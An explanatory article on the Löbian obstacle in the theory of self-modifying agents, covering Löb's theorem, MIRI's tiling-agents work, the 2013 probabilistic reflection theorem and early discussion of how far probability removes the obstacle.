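# How much did probabilistic reflection solve for self-modifying agents?

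## Why an agent that relies on proof cannot fully trust its successor

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying agents, which are computer programs that can rewrite their own code or build other programs to carry on their work. The rewritten version or new program is called the agent's successor, and the agent has to decide whether to trust it. If the agent accepts only what it can prove, it cannot fully trust an equally strong successor, because a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that it cannot prove the successor will draw only true conclusions.

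Most work on the problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI systems in line with human interests, and from its collaborators. In 2013 and again in 2016, some of these researchers proposed that the agent reason with probabilities instead of proofs. It is still disputed whether that removed the obstacle or only weakened what an agent can guarantee about its successors.

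MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced an introduction to Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, explains why the institute cares about this theorem of arithmetic. The theorem shows, in about the simplest setting there is, the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. A self-modifying agent does this all the time.

### An agent that acts only on proof

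Most later work starts from a model in a 2013 draft paper on "tiling agents". Yudkowsky (2013) announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* and credited the research to himself and Marcello Herreshoff, with refinements from two MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013.

The agent in the draft performs an action only when it has found a proof that the action is safe, meaning that it achieves the agent's goal or, at worst, changes nothing. The proof must be in a theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Building another agent is also an action, so before the parent builds a child, it must prove in T that everything the child goes on to do will be safe.

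Suppose that the child follows the same rule and uses the same theory T. The parent can read the child's source code, and from the code it can prove this in T:

- For every action b, if the child does b, then T proves that b is safe.

What the parent needs is slightly different:

- For every action b, if the child does b, then b is safe.

The two statements differ only in the words "T proves that". To get from one to the other the parent needs a bridge:

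- For every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The parent can rely on T for its own actions without being able to prove the bridge. It acts each time it finds a proof in T that some action is safe, so it only has to accept proofs one at a time. Proving the bridge means proving in T that every such proof, including those nobody has found yet, has a true conclusion. By Löb's theorem, T proves the bridge only if T already proves that every action b is safe, including the disastrous ones. If every action were safe, the parent would have no reason to want a careful child, so the bridge can't be proved in any case where it would be useful.

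### Löb's theorem and its proof

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb's theorem began as an answer to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Kurt Gödel had made famous the opposite case, a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and is therefore true but unprovable. Löb answered Henkin in 1955 with a more general result. A consistent theory T that contains arithmetic can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for sentences S that T already proves. This is surprising because everything that Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) proves about the whole numbers is true. Yet if Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a sentence, it also cannot prove that the sentence would be true if it were provable.

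The proof needs three facts about provability, which Löb set out in the same paper:

1. If T proves A, then T proves that T proves A.
2. T proves that provability respects inference: if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B.
3. T proves the first fact about itself: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". To show that T proves S, we can use the technique Gödel used for his own sentence to construct a sentence L such that T proves that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".

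Next, we reason inside T. Suppose L is provable. Then "if T proves L, then S" is provable, since it is L spelled out. By the third fact, it is also provable that L is provable. By the second fact, S is then provable. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". With the starting assumption, T therefore proves "if T proves L, then S". This is the sentence L, so T proves L. By the first fact, T also proves that T proves L. Combining this with "if T proves L, then S", T proves S.

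When S is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, and T can prove that only if it also proves 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. For the same reason, adding the bridge to T as an axiom about the enlarged theory itself would not fix the agent. The enlarged theory would prove everything, so the agent could find a proof that any given action is safe.

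Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same problem in a different design. Their agent has a default action for each situation, called the fallback policy, and a clever component that its builders do not fully trust, called the suggester. The suggester may propose a different action, but it has to attach a proof in T that the proposal's expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposal if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent never does worse, in expectation, than its default. The agent cannot use the same argument to justify a successor with the same design, because the argument requires the further step of assuming that T's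 theorems are true. T could supply that step only if it already proved that the successor's fallback policy was the worst possible policy, and a designer would hardly want T to prove that.

Fallenstein and Soares found the same problem in an older design, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This program rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. It cannot prove that a new machine is reliable if that machine checks proofs in the same theory, T. It must also prove that rewriting is better than staying as it is. Since T does not prove its own consistency, the machine cannot rule out that, if left unchanged, it will find a contradiction in T and use it to "prove" that it should switch to the best possible policy. So it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

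### A chain that runs down

The parent can approve one kind of successor, which relies on a weaker theory than the parent does. T cannot prove its own theorems true, but a stronger theory can prove them true. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus the axioms "whatever T0 proves is true", and let T2 be T1 plus "whatever T1 proves is true". This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the axioms added at each step cover only the theory below.

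Suppose there are three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol, where Ann builds Bob and Bob builds Carol. Ann relies on T2, which contains the bridge for T1, so she can approve Bob if he relies on T1. Bob can approve Carol if she relies on T0, the lowest theory in the sequence. Carol can still act in the world, but she cannot approve a copy of herself. She also cannot justify leaving her own code in charge tomorrow, because these models treat that as a choice of successor like any other. She can hand over only to an agent with a theory weaker than ZFC, such as one that relies only on Peano arithmetic.

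Starting with a higher theory only delays the point at which the agent can no longer rewrite itself. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that begins at T7 and can rewrite itself seven times. An agent could instead start with a theory above every Tn, but it must still pick a particular Tn for its child, which leaves only finitely many further rewrites. Extending the numbering further into the infinite does not remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that logicians use to count past infinity) ends after finitely many steps.

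Each successor has a weaker theory than its parent and can prove less mathematics, which is a step backward for an agent meant to improve itself. Goodstein sequences are an example. A sequence starts with a whole number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2. The next number comes from changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. The numbers can become enormous, but every sequence eventually reaches zero. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, but not for all of them at once. The general statement follows if we add the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. A parent with this stronger theory can therefore prove that a program computing these sequences always halts, while a child with only Peano arithmetic has to check them one by one.

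Logicians at MIRI found ways to extend the proof-based approach. One construction in the 2013 draft is an endless series of theories in which each may rely on the next under a certain condition. The condition holds at every step if set theory is consistent, but the theories cannot prove that it does. Every agent in the series keeps at least the strength of a fixed base theory. A strange drawback is that the first theory in the series proves that ordinary set theory contains a contradiction. Benja Fallenstein then found an endless series of theories that prove only true things, and in which each theory implies that whatever the next one proves is true, though only for sentences of a restricted form. These sentences state that some condition holds at every time t, where a computer could check the condition for any given t. One such condition is "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world."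 Fallenstein and Soares thought this approach more promising, and showed how to fit an agent that maximises a discounted sum of future rewards into the restricted form. They still described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

### Tiling and the Vingean principle

The chain lacks a property that repeats from each agent to its successor. A property tiles if agents that have it do not want to create successors that lack it. The word comes from the way one tile repeats across a floor. Relying on T2 does not tile, since Ann relies on T2 but can approve only a successor that does not.

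In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent at one moment trusts another if, given the chance to make any of a stated set of modifications to the other, it does not prefer to. They add that a desirable property will rarely tile by itself. An agent that avoids harm today will avoid harm tomorrow only if the reasoning that leads it to keep avoiding harm also survives, so an argument for tiling usually has to cover the agent's whole architecture. They also point out that a human can take the parent's place, and the question then becomes when people can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions.

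A parent could trust its child without the bridge if it worked out in advance everything the child would do and checked each action itself. The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, rules this out by requiring that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on the subject, argues that an agent that could predict its smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean reflection*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the point with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to conclude that it would try to win.

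The principle explains why MIRI studied proof even though its researchers thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. A proof can cover every action the child might take without listing them, as the statements about "every action b" do above. The usual mathematics of rational choice does not readily allow this, because an ordinary expected-utility calculation requires a prediction of what will follow each choice. When the choice is to build a successor, that includes everything the successor does. Some models avoid this difficulty by assumption, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which takes for granted that its future versions will maximise expected utility.

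Fallenstein and Soares had two more reasons for the choice. First, formal logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world but natural for reasoning about source code, and they expected self-improving systems to use it wherever very high confidence was needed. Second, they expected the same problems to recur in some form in frameworks that do not use proof, an expectation that any approach based on probability tests.

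### Why probability looked like a way out

Fallenstein and Soares's agents could already use probabilities to reason about their environment. The new idea was to use probabilities for mathematics as well, to represent logical uncertainty, which is an agent's uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not worked out. Examples include whether a long program halts and what a successor's code will output tomorrow.

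A reasoner that may be slightly unsure of itself does not have to prove that everything its successor concludes is true, which is the statement Löb's theorem rules out. It can rely on something like "if my successor is confident of S, then S is very likely, give or take a small error", and an agent that weighs expected utilities loses little from a small error. How the errors add up over a long line of successors is a separate problem.

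Löb's theorem can fail when "T proves S" is replaced with "the agent gives S a probability above 90 per cent". If the theorem carried over, the agent could prove "if I give S a probability above 90 per cent, then S" only for those S that it already proves. But suppose the agent knows its own probabilities at least approximately, and knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one. It can then prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability far below 90 per cent. The "if" part of the conditional for 0 = 1 is therefore provably false, so the agent can prove the conditional even though it cannot prove 0 = 1. No consistent theory T can use the same argument for "T proves S", because it would have to prove that it does not prove 0 = 1, which is the statement of its own consistency.

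In the probabilistic setting, Löb's proof breaks down at the third fact about provability, that whatever is provable is provably provable. An agent that gives A a probability above 90 per cent can be sure only that this probability is above 90 per cent minus some tiny amount. The amount can be as small as one likes but never zero, so the last steps of the proof no longer follow.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but they say that he gave no positive tiling result on that basis. This leaves a large gap, because showing that an impossibility proof fails does not provide an agent that knows its own probabilities in the required way, let alone one that uses them to choose a successor. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) announced a theorem by Paul Christiano and others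 that such self-knowledge is possible in principle. It said that the obstacle still stood, and that concluding otherwise would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

### Five questions for a proposed solution

An agent that avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem may still be far from able to build good successors. Five questions help assess how much a given proposal achieves.

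1. Is the self-trust consistent at undiminished strength? Ann, who can approve only a successor weaker than herself, has consistency without undiminished strength. A theory that vouches for all its own theorems has the strength and is inconsistent. Where a proposal allows a small error, it matters how small the error is and whether it grows from one generation to the next.

2. Can the agent itself use it? A mathematician who looks at a system from outside may be able to show that it is reliable, as Fallenstein and Soares could for their agent with the suggester. That does nothing for the agent's own decisions unless the agent can carry out the same reasoning in its own terms.

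3. Is it computable? A proof that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists gives a programmer nothing to run. Yudkowsky conceded that the 2013 theorem was of this kind.

4. Does it lead the agent to approve successors? Trust in a successor's beliefs concerns sentences. Approval of a successor is a decision, and it depends also on what the successor wants, what it will observe and what else the agent could have done with the opportunity.

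5. Does it avoid approving bad ones? Too much trust is as dangerous as too little. In the procrastination paradox, each agent in an endless sequence leaves a task to the next, sure that it will get done, and so no agent ever does it. Fallenstein and Soares observed that an agent which relies on ordinary set theory does the task at once, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from trusting the next agent to do it. Whoever removes the obstacle removes that protection too and has to put something else in its place.

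## The 2013 probabilistic reflection theorem and the first verdicts on it

Before the theorem, researchers who discussed the Löbian obstacle online had no clear idea how probability would help. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had looked for a solution in logical uncertainty and had not found one. One participant suspected that self-reference would cause trouble there too, in a different form, once somebody had a concrete proposal to test.

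The proposal came from Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, who brought it to a week-long MIRI workshop. The workshop took place in November 2012, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of a discussion between a grant-maker and MIRI's staff. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano spent the week with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proving that one version after another could not work or would not yield a self-modifying AI. On the day after the workshop was due to end, they finally reached a version that looked as if it might work.

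The four released a draft paper in March 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presented the result as a "loophole" in a 1936 theorem about truth by the logician Alfred Tarski.

### Tarski's limit and the move to probability

Tarski's theorem is that no consistent language that can express arithmetic contains a predicate True such that True('φ') holds exactly when the sentence φ does. Such a language can describe its own sentences because each sentence can be given a code number, and the quotation marks mean that True applies to the code number of φ. If the language did contain this predicate, the technique Gödel used would produce a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", and G would be true if and only if it was not true.

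The draft's introduction, which MIRI excerpted, describes two common responses. The more popular is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a second, richer language. This resembles the chain of Ann, Bob and Carol, since each language can describe truth only for the ones below it. The other is to accept that sentences like G are neither true nor false. According to the draft, this leaves no way to test within the language whether a sentence is undefined, and it makes many useful statements about the language undefined along with the paradoxes.

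Christiano and his co-authors instead gave every sentence a probability. They required these probabilities to be coherent, which they defined using models. A model is a mathematical structure in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. A probability assignment P is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the models so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. A coherent P gives tautologies a probability of 1 and contradictions a probability of 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ).

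The converse also holds. Suppose P obeys these rules and assigns equal numbers to logically equivalent sentences. We can go through all the sentences in order and, whenever the ones chosen so far leave the next one open, add either it or its negation at random, with the odds given by P. The resulting theory settles every sentence and contains φ with probability P(φ).

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" fixes a theory T, which can be as weak as Peano arithmetic, and puts weight only on models in which T's axioms are true. Every theorem of T then has probability 1, however long its shortest proof. A reasoner with these probabilities is uncertain only about sentences that T neither proves nor refutes. This uncertainty is much narrower than a real agent's uncertainty about what its successor's code will output tomorrow. When a commenter asked whether the approach could assign a probability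 to a famous unsolved problem, the reply was that the probability must already be 0 or 1 unless T leaves the problem open, and that the only way to find out which is to solve it.

### A reasoner that knows its own probabilities

The next step is to add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention the reasoner's own probabilities. In what follows, P(φ) is the probability that the reasoner actually gives to φ, and P('φ') is the symbol for that probability inside the language. The probabilistic reflection principle connects the two:

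- For all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The principle covers every φ in the enlarged language, including sentences that mention P. The theorem states that if T is consistent, some coherent P gives probability 1 to all of T and satisfies the principle.

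The strict inequalities are there because of sentences such as G, which is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.5" and so is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.5.

Suppose that P(G) is 0.4. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that P('G') lies between 0.3 and 0.45, and so is certain that P('G') is below 0.5. That statement is G itself, so P(G) must be 1, not 0.4. If P(G) is 0.6 instead, the reasoner is certain that P('G') lies between 0.55 and 0.7. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) must be 0. The same argument rules out every value except 0.5.

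If P(G) = 0.5, the contradiction doesn't arise. The reasoner is certain that P('G') lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but every such interval includes numbers on both sides of 0.5, so the reasoner can't tell from them whether P('G') is below 0.5. It can assign probability one half to P('G') being very slightly below 0.5, and one half to it being exactly 0.5 or very slightly above. If the principle also required exact knowledge, a reasoner with P(G) = 0.5 would have to be certain that P('G') = 0.5. It would then be certain that G was false, which contradicts P(G) = 0.5, so no value of P(G) would be possible.

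Yudkowsky illustrated this with a threshold of 30 per cent, where the reasoner thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that the probability is just under the threshold and a 70 per cent chance that it is just over. One reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* tried the puzzle on a friend studying physics, who suggested after two minutes that the answer should be like a delta function around 30 per cent. A delta function is physicists' name for a quantity concentrated at a single point.

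The sentence G also shows that the theorem is not trivial. Another reader noticed that the draft stated the principle only for sentences that do not mention P, a version that would be trivial because probabilities of 0 and 1 alone would satisfy it. The restriction was a typing error, and the proof already covered the whole enlarged language, where G must have a probability between 0 and 1.

### Why such probabilities exist

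The proof works with all the coherent assignments of probabilities at once and shows that at least one of them describes itself correctly, but it doesn't construct P.

1. Consider the set of all coherent assignments on the enlarged language that give T's axioms probability 1. Each is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence. The set isn't empty, because T is consistent and so has a model, and all the weight can go on that model. A mixture of two assignments in the set is also in the set. The set is compact as well, which means here that every sequence of assignments has a subsequence that converges to an assignment in the set.

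2. For each assignment P, write down its self-description. This is the list of all sentences "a < P('φ') < b" for which P(φ) really does lie between a and b. Then collect every assignment that is certain of everything on P's list. Call this collection f(P).

3. Check that f(P) always has a member. T was written before the symbol P joined the language, so its axioms place no limits on what the symbol means. In a model of T the symbol can therefore stand for exactly the values that P assigns, and an assignment that puts all its weight there is certain of the whole list. Mixtures of members of f(P) also belong to f(P).

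4. Check that f behaves well in the limit. Suppose that a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on converges to P, that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on converges to Q, and that each Q in the sequence is certain of the self-description of the matching P. Then Q must be certain of the self-description of the limit P. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the values in the sequence also lie between a and b from some point on. From there on every Q in the sequence gives "a < P('φ') < b" probability 1, and so does their limit.

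5. Apply an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Under the conditions just checked, some P is a member of its own f(P). This P is certain of its own self-description, as the reflection principle requires.

The fourth step would fail if the principle used closed intervals, which include the endpoints a and b. For example, the values 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on converge to 0.5, which is in the closed interval from 0.4 to 0.5. None of the values before the limit are in that interval, so we could not infer from them whether Q is certain of it. Christiano said the group had tried closed intervals "a fair bit" without success.

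Readers also checked the fixed-point theorem. Kakutani's original version covers only spaces with finitely many dimensions, but the proof needs infinitely many, one for each sentence. Textbooks already had a version for infinitely many dimensions, so only the citation needed correcting.

### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Yudkowsky's post left open what all this did to Löb's theorem. On 26 April 2013 Stuart Armstrong published an analysis that replaces "T proves A" in Löb's argument with "the reasoner gives A at least a certain probability". For the reasoner to prove something, in his sense, is for it to show it with probability 1. Löb's three facts about provability then become rules with small margins of error:

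1. If the reasoner can prove A, it can prove that its probability for A is as close to 1 as one likes.
2. The reasoner can prove that if it gives A at least 95.1 per cent, it is all but certain that it gives A at least 95 per cent. The margin, here 0.1 of a percentage point, can be as small as one likes but not zero.
3. Doubts add up. If the reasoner has a doubt of at most 2 per cent about "A implies B" and at most 3 per cent about A, it has a doubt of at most 5 per cent about B.

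Suppose that for some sentence Q the reasoner can prove "if I assign Q a probability of at least 90 per cent, then Q". A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would imply that it can prove Q. An imitation of Löb's proof would start with a sentence L equivalent to "if I assign L a probability of at least 95 per cent, then Q".

Suppose the reasoner gives L at least 95.1 per cent. By the second rule, it is almost certain that it gives L at least 95 per cent. This and L together imply Q. The reasoner's doubt about L is at most 4.9 per cent and its doubt about the other premise is tiny, so it gives Q a probability at worst slightly below 95.1 per cent. That is above 90 per cent, so Q is true by the starting assumption. The reasoner has therefore proved "if I give L at least 95.1 per cent, then Q".

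At this stage of Löb's own proof, the sentence just proved is L itself, and Q soon follows. Here the sentence just proved is slightly weaker than L, because L covers every probability from 95 per cent upwards and the reasoner has proved nothing about those from 95 up to 95.1 per cent. Any smaller margin in the second rule would still leave a gap, though a narrower one.

This alone would show only that one proof fails. One commenter asked whether a different proof might succeed, and another asked whether the margin had any justification besides blocking the theorem. Armstrong's counterexample, which takes F to be the contradiction 0 = 1, answers both questions. A reasoner that knows the probabilities of F and "not F" add up to 1 can prove "if I give F at least 90 per cent, then F", although it can disprove F itself.

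The argument works for any threshold above zero, not just 90 per cent, as long as the reasoner can prove that its probability for F is below that threshold. The reasoner only needs to know that the two probabilities add up to 1 to within an arbitrarily small error. The margin in the second rule is therefore unavoidable. If it were zero, Löb's proof would work and the reasoner would prove F.

The counterexample is also better supported than the analysis of the proof. Armstrong offered his three rules as reasonable but did not derive all of them from Christiano's theorem, and one commenter could not tell whether Christiano's probabilities had to satisfy the third. The counterexample doesn't need the second or third rule. For Christiano's P, it follows almost immediately, because P(F) is 0 and the reflection principle makes the reasoner certain that P('F') is below 1 per cent.

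Armstrong's counterexample doesn't rule out one version of Löb's theorem: whenever a reasoner can prove "if I give A any probability above zero, then A", it can also prove A. He didn't think this a serious flaw. A reasoner that knows its own probabilities only approximately can almost never rule out that its probability for A is slightly above zero, so the "if" condition is very weak.

### Objections from the first readers

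Abram Demski objected that the reflection principle is only a one-way implication. If P(φ) lies between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does, but the principle does not guarantee that P(φ) lies between a and b whenever the reasoner is certain that it does. Earlier theories of truth had also kept only one half of Tarski's equivalence, and in some of them both a sentence and its negation counted as true. Demski asked whether a reasoner could satisfy the principle trivially by being certain of every claim about its own probabilities.

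Christiano replied in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that coherence prevents this, because a coherent reasoner cannot be certain both that P('φ') is below 0.3 and that it is above 0.7. The other direction also follows from the first, in a slightly weaker form:

- If P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that P(φ) is 0.8. The reasoner is certain that P('φ') lies between 0.79 and 0.81, so it assigns probability 0 to the claim that P('φ') lies between 0.2 and 0.7. It does the same for any claim about its own probabilities that is wrong by more than a tiny amount.

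The remaining gap is the difference between "<" in one direction and "≤" in the other. The reasoner can make arbitrarily precise statements about its own probabilities, but not exact ones. Christiano said he would prefer exact statements but was happy to accept the limitation, since he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers work with, when he writes code. Another commenter worried about "leaving money on the table" and would have accepted a small error only if someone had shown that nothing better was possible.

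Armstrong gave an example in which the small error looks worse. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "−1 < P('G') < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore certain of G, so P(G) must be exactly 1. But then G is false of the actual P, so the reasoner is certain of a false sentence about itself. Christiano accepted the example and said that the reasoner can be mistaken about P by an infinitesimal amount, and therefore about whether P(G) is exactly 1 or slightly less.

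He also pointed out, more importantly for self-trust, that each instance of the reflection principle, for a particular φ and particular numbers a and b, is true and has probability 1. The general statement that the principle holds for every φ is also true, but P assigns it probability 0. An outside observer can prove the general principle, but the reasoner rejects it. This failure of inner reflection became a main subject of later work. Christiano said he wanted a formalism in which one can have thoughts like "Everything I think is pretty likely to be true". The 2013 theorem provides something close to this thought for each individual sentence, but not the general claim about everything the reasoner thinks.

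Another reader pointed out that the models behind these probabilities must contain positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Let G now be equivalent to "P('G') = 0". If P(G) were above zero, it would be above some fraction such as 1/1,000. The reasoner would then be certain that P('G') was above 1/1,000, and so certain that G was false, which would make P(G) zero. So P(G) must be zero, and the reasoner is certain that G is false and P('G') is not zero. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that P('G') is below every ordinary positive fraction. P('G') is therefore one of these very small positive numbers in every model that carries any weight.

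The ordinary number line contains no such infinitesimals, so the models must be nonstandard ones that include extra numbers. The reply was that the paper acknowledges this and that nonstandard models are essential to the approach. A participant in the discussion suggested a way to make sense of them. An agent might compute an endless series of better approximations to P. The symbol inside the language would then describe the whole series, while the actual P would be the ordinary number the series converges to. The participant called this "rather handwavy" and did not know whether formalizing it would be useful.

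### How much did it solve?

Outside MIRI, the mathematician John Baez wrote about the draft on Google+ and then at greater length on his blog. One commenter reported having considerably more confidence in MIRI because established mathematicians were interested. Judgments about the Löbian obstacle itself were more divided.

Armstrong, among the more optimistic, concluded that what was left of Löb's theorem posed no real problem for identical probabilistic systems that trust each other to within an arbitrarily small bound. A commenter under his post asked whether it was another very difficult problem to design an ideal AI that can modify itself without weakening its mathematics. The reply was that this was "pretty much done", because an agent could trust its future copies probabilistically without any loss of strength, but that the agent would still need a P that was both well defined and computable,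 which was "not a trivial task".

Whether a small bound is good enough depends on how many successors there are. If each of 1,000 steps adds a doubt of 0.001, the doubts add up to 1, and this total guarantees nothing about the last successor. If the steps failed independently, the chance that all of them held would be about 37 per cent. If the first doubt is 0.001 and each later one is half the one before, the total stays below 0.002 however many successors there are. Armstrong's margins can be as small as one likes, so his analysis doesn't rule out this second pattern, but somebody would have to design successors that follow it.

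Yudkowsky was more cautious than Armstrong. He thought the theorem might be a fundamental triumph over Tarski's limit and important mathematical news, but he believed the obstacle would remain until someone supplied a computable version and a walkthrough for a self-modifying agent. The discussion under his post shows how far off both the computable version and the walkthrough were.

On the first, a reader asked whether P would become computable if the reflection principle required slightly less than complete certainty. It would not, because the 2013 construction still makes P assign probability 1 to every theorem of T. No computer program can even give a value above one half to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and a value below one half to every sentence it refutes. If one could, Gödel's technique would yield a sentence R equivalent to "the program's value for R is not above one half". Peano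 arithmetic can verify the output of any program that finishes. If the output for R is above one half, Peano arithmetic refutes R, so the value should have been below one half. If the output is one half or less, Peano arithmetic proves R, so the value should have been above one half. A computable theory would therefore have to give up certainty about some of T's theorems.

The second gap concerns decisions. A commenter built a case in which an agent satisfies the whole theorem but still chooses badly. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. The agent must choose between action A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and action B, which always pays 5. G has a 90 per cent chance of being false, so A is worth 9 on average and the agent should choose it.

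But suppose the agent judges each action by what it would expect if it took that action. One assignment that meets all the theorem's conditions makes the agent certain that it will choose B. The reflection principle then places almost no limits on what the agent believes would be true if it chose A, because that choice has probability zero. The agent can believe that if it chose A, G would be more likely true than not. It then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it was certain it would.

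The commenter was thinking of an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the response the agent's prior beliefs favour, without updating on its observations. Another participant had already tried to combine the theorem with UDT, had run into similar trouble, and thought the combination would need more insights. The theorem seemed a better fit for classical game theory, where an agent can calculate the expected payoff of each action directly instead of asking what its own choice would reveal. The participant sketched an argument that players who do this will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

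Neither of these proposals includes an agent that builds a successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the draft that Yudkowsky was still writing when the theorem appeared, but it did not fill this gap either. The abstract offers only "a very crude extension" of the proof-based approach to probabilistic environments and leaves open the problem of finding a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents.

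Under Armstrong's post, one reader asked whether the new work was as significant an advance towards safe AI as Cox's theorem, an argument that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, or Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning about cause and effect. Someone who had attended part of the workshop said no, though they thought the result worthwhile, and ranked Pearl's kind of work well above Cox's theorem. Another commenter agreed with that ranking, arguing that Cox had supplied a further argument for using probability, while Pearl's graphical models had changed how people calculate with it. This commenter thought Armstrong's finding was not very significant by itself, because it described a kind of probability system that might not exist, but that a working variant of Christiano's system would be significant.

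Researchers at MIRI still regarded the question as open at the end of 2013. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post written at the institute's December workshop, describes a mathematician who accepts a theorem because her thesis adviser vouches for it. The adviser accepted it from her own adviser, and so on back through an infinite past, so nobody has ever proved it. The example was meant to show that an agent may sometimes be right to refuse to trust others who reason exactly as it does.

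A reader of the post asked why any of this mattered for real AI, since even a tiny chance of error in the theorem prover would seem to ruin both the problem and the proposed solutions. Someone replying on behalf of the researchers agreed that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, but said that nobody yet really understood how to do that for logical statements. The respondent said the problems might disappear in the probabilistic setting, but saw "no reason to consider this overwhelmingly likely", and added that if they remained, some of the insights from deductive logic would probably carry over.

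One commenter in the thread still saw no reason why attaching probabilities to other people's statements wouldn't solve the problem. The commenter argued that trust weakens with each link in a long chain, until somebody needs the conclusion badly enough to check it. Anyone who claimed that this could not work for machines had "a bit of a steep hill to climb", in the commenter's view, because people seem to manage in roughly this way.

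## Limits that the researchers themselves found, 2013 to 2015

In 2013, Christiano noticed that his reasoner obeys the reflection principle but assigns probability 0 to the general statement that it does. Over the next two years, he and others at or around MIRI found that this is hard to repair. They also found that the new kind of self-trust lets an agent put off a task forever.

### Outer and inner reflection

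Outer reflection is the principle as an outside observer would state it: whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. Inner reflection is the same principle believed by the system itself, so that the reasoner accepts this general statement:

- For every φ, a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P(φ) < b') = 1.

An agent with only outer reflection is at a disadvantage when it considers a successor of the same design, because it cannot explain in its own terms why, in general, the successor's opinions about itself are reliable.

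Some partial combinations are possible. One coherent P satisfies outer reflection and assigns probability 1 to its own coherence. Another assigns probability 1 to its own coherence and to inner reflection but does not satisfy outer reflection, so it assigns probability 1 to the false claim that it represents its own probabilities correctly.

A researcher working with Christiano and Fallenstein proved that the full combination is impossible. If a coherent P satisfies outer reflection, it gives probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies inner reflection. Previously, it was known only that such a P could not be certain of this statement.

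To see why, call the statement R, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1".

1. By outer reflection, P(G) = 1, as in Armstrong's example of 2013, which used almost the same sentence.
2. Now reason inside the system, and suppose that R and G are both true. G means that P('G') is below 1. By inner reflection, "P('G') < 1" has probability 1. But this sentence is equivalent to G, and a coherent system gives equivalent sentences the same probability. So P('G') = 1, which contradicts G.
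3. R therefore implies that G is false. The reasoner gives "G is false" probability 0, so it must give R probability 0 too.

The second step uses inner reflection only for the sentence G, so a reasoner that is certain of its own coherence must reject even this single instance of the principle. Christiano had remarked that each separate instance has probability 1, but for such a reasoner this holds only with a small margin of error.

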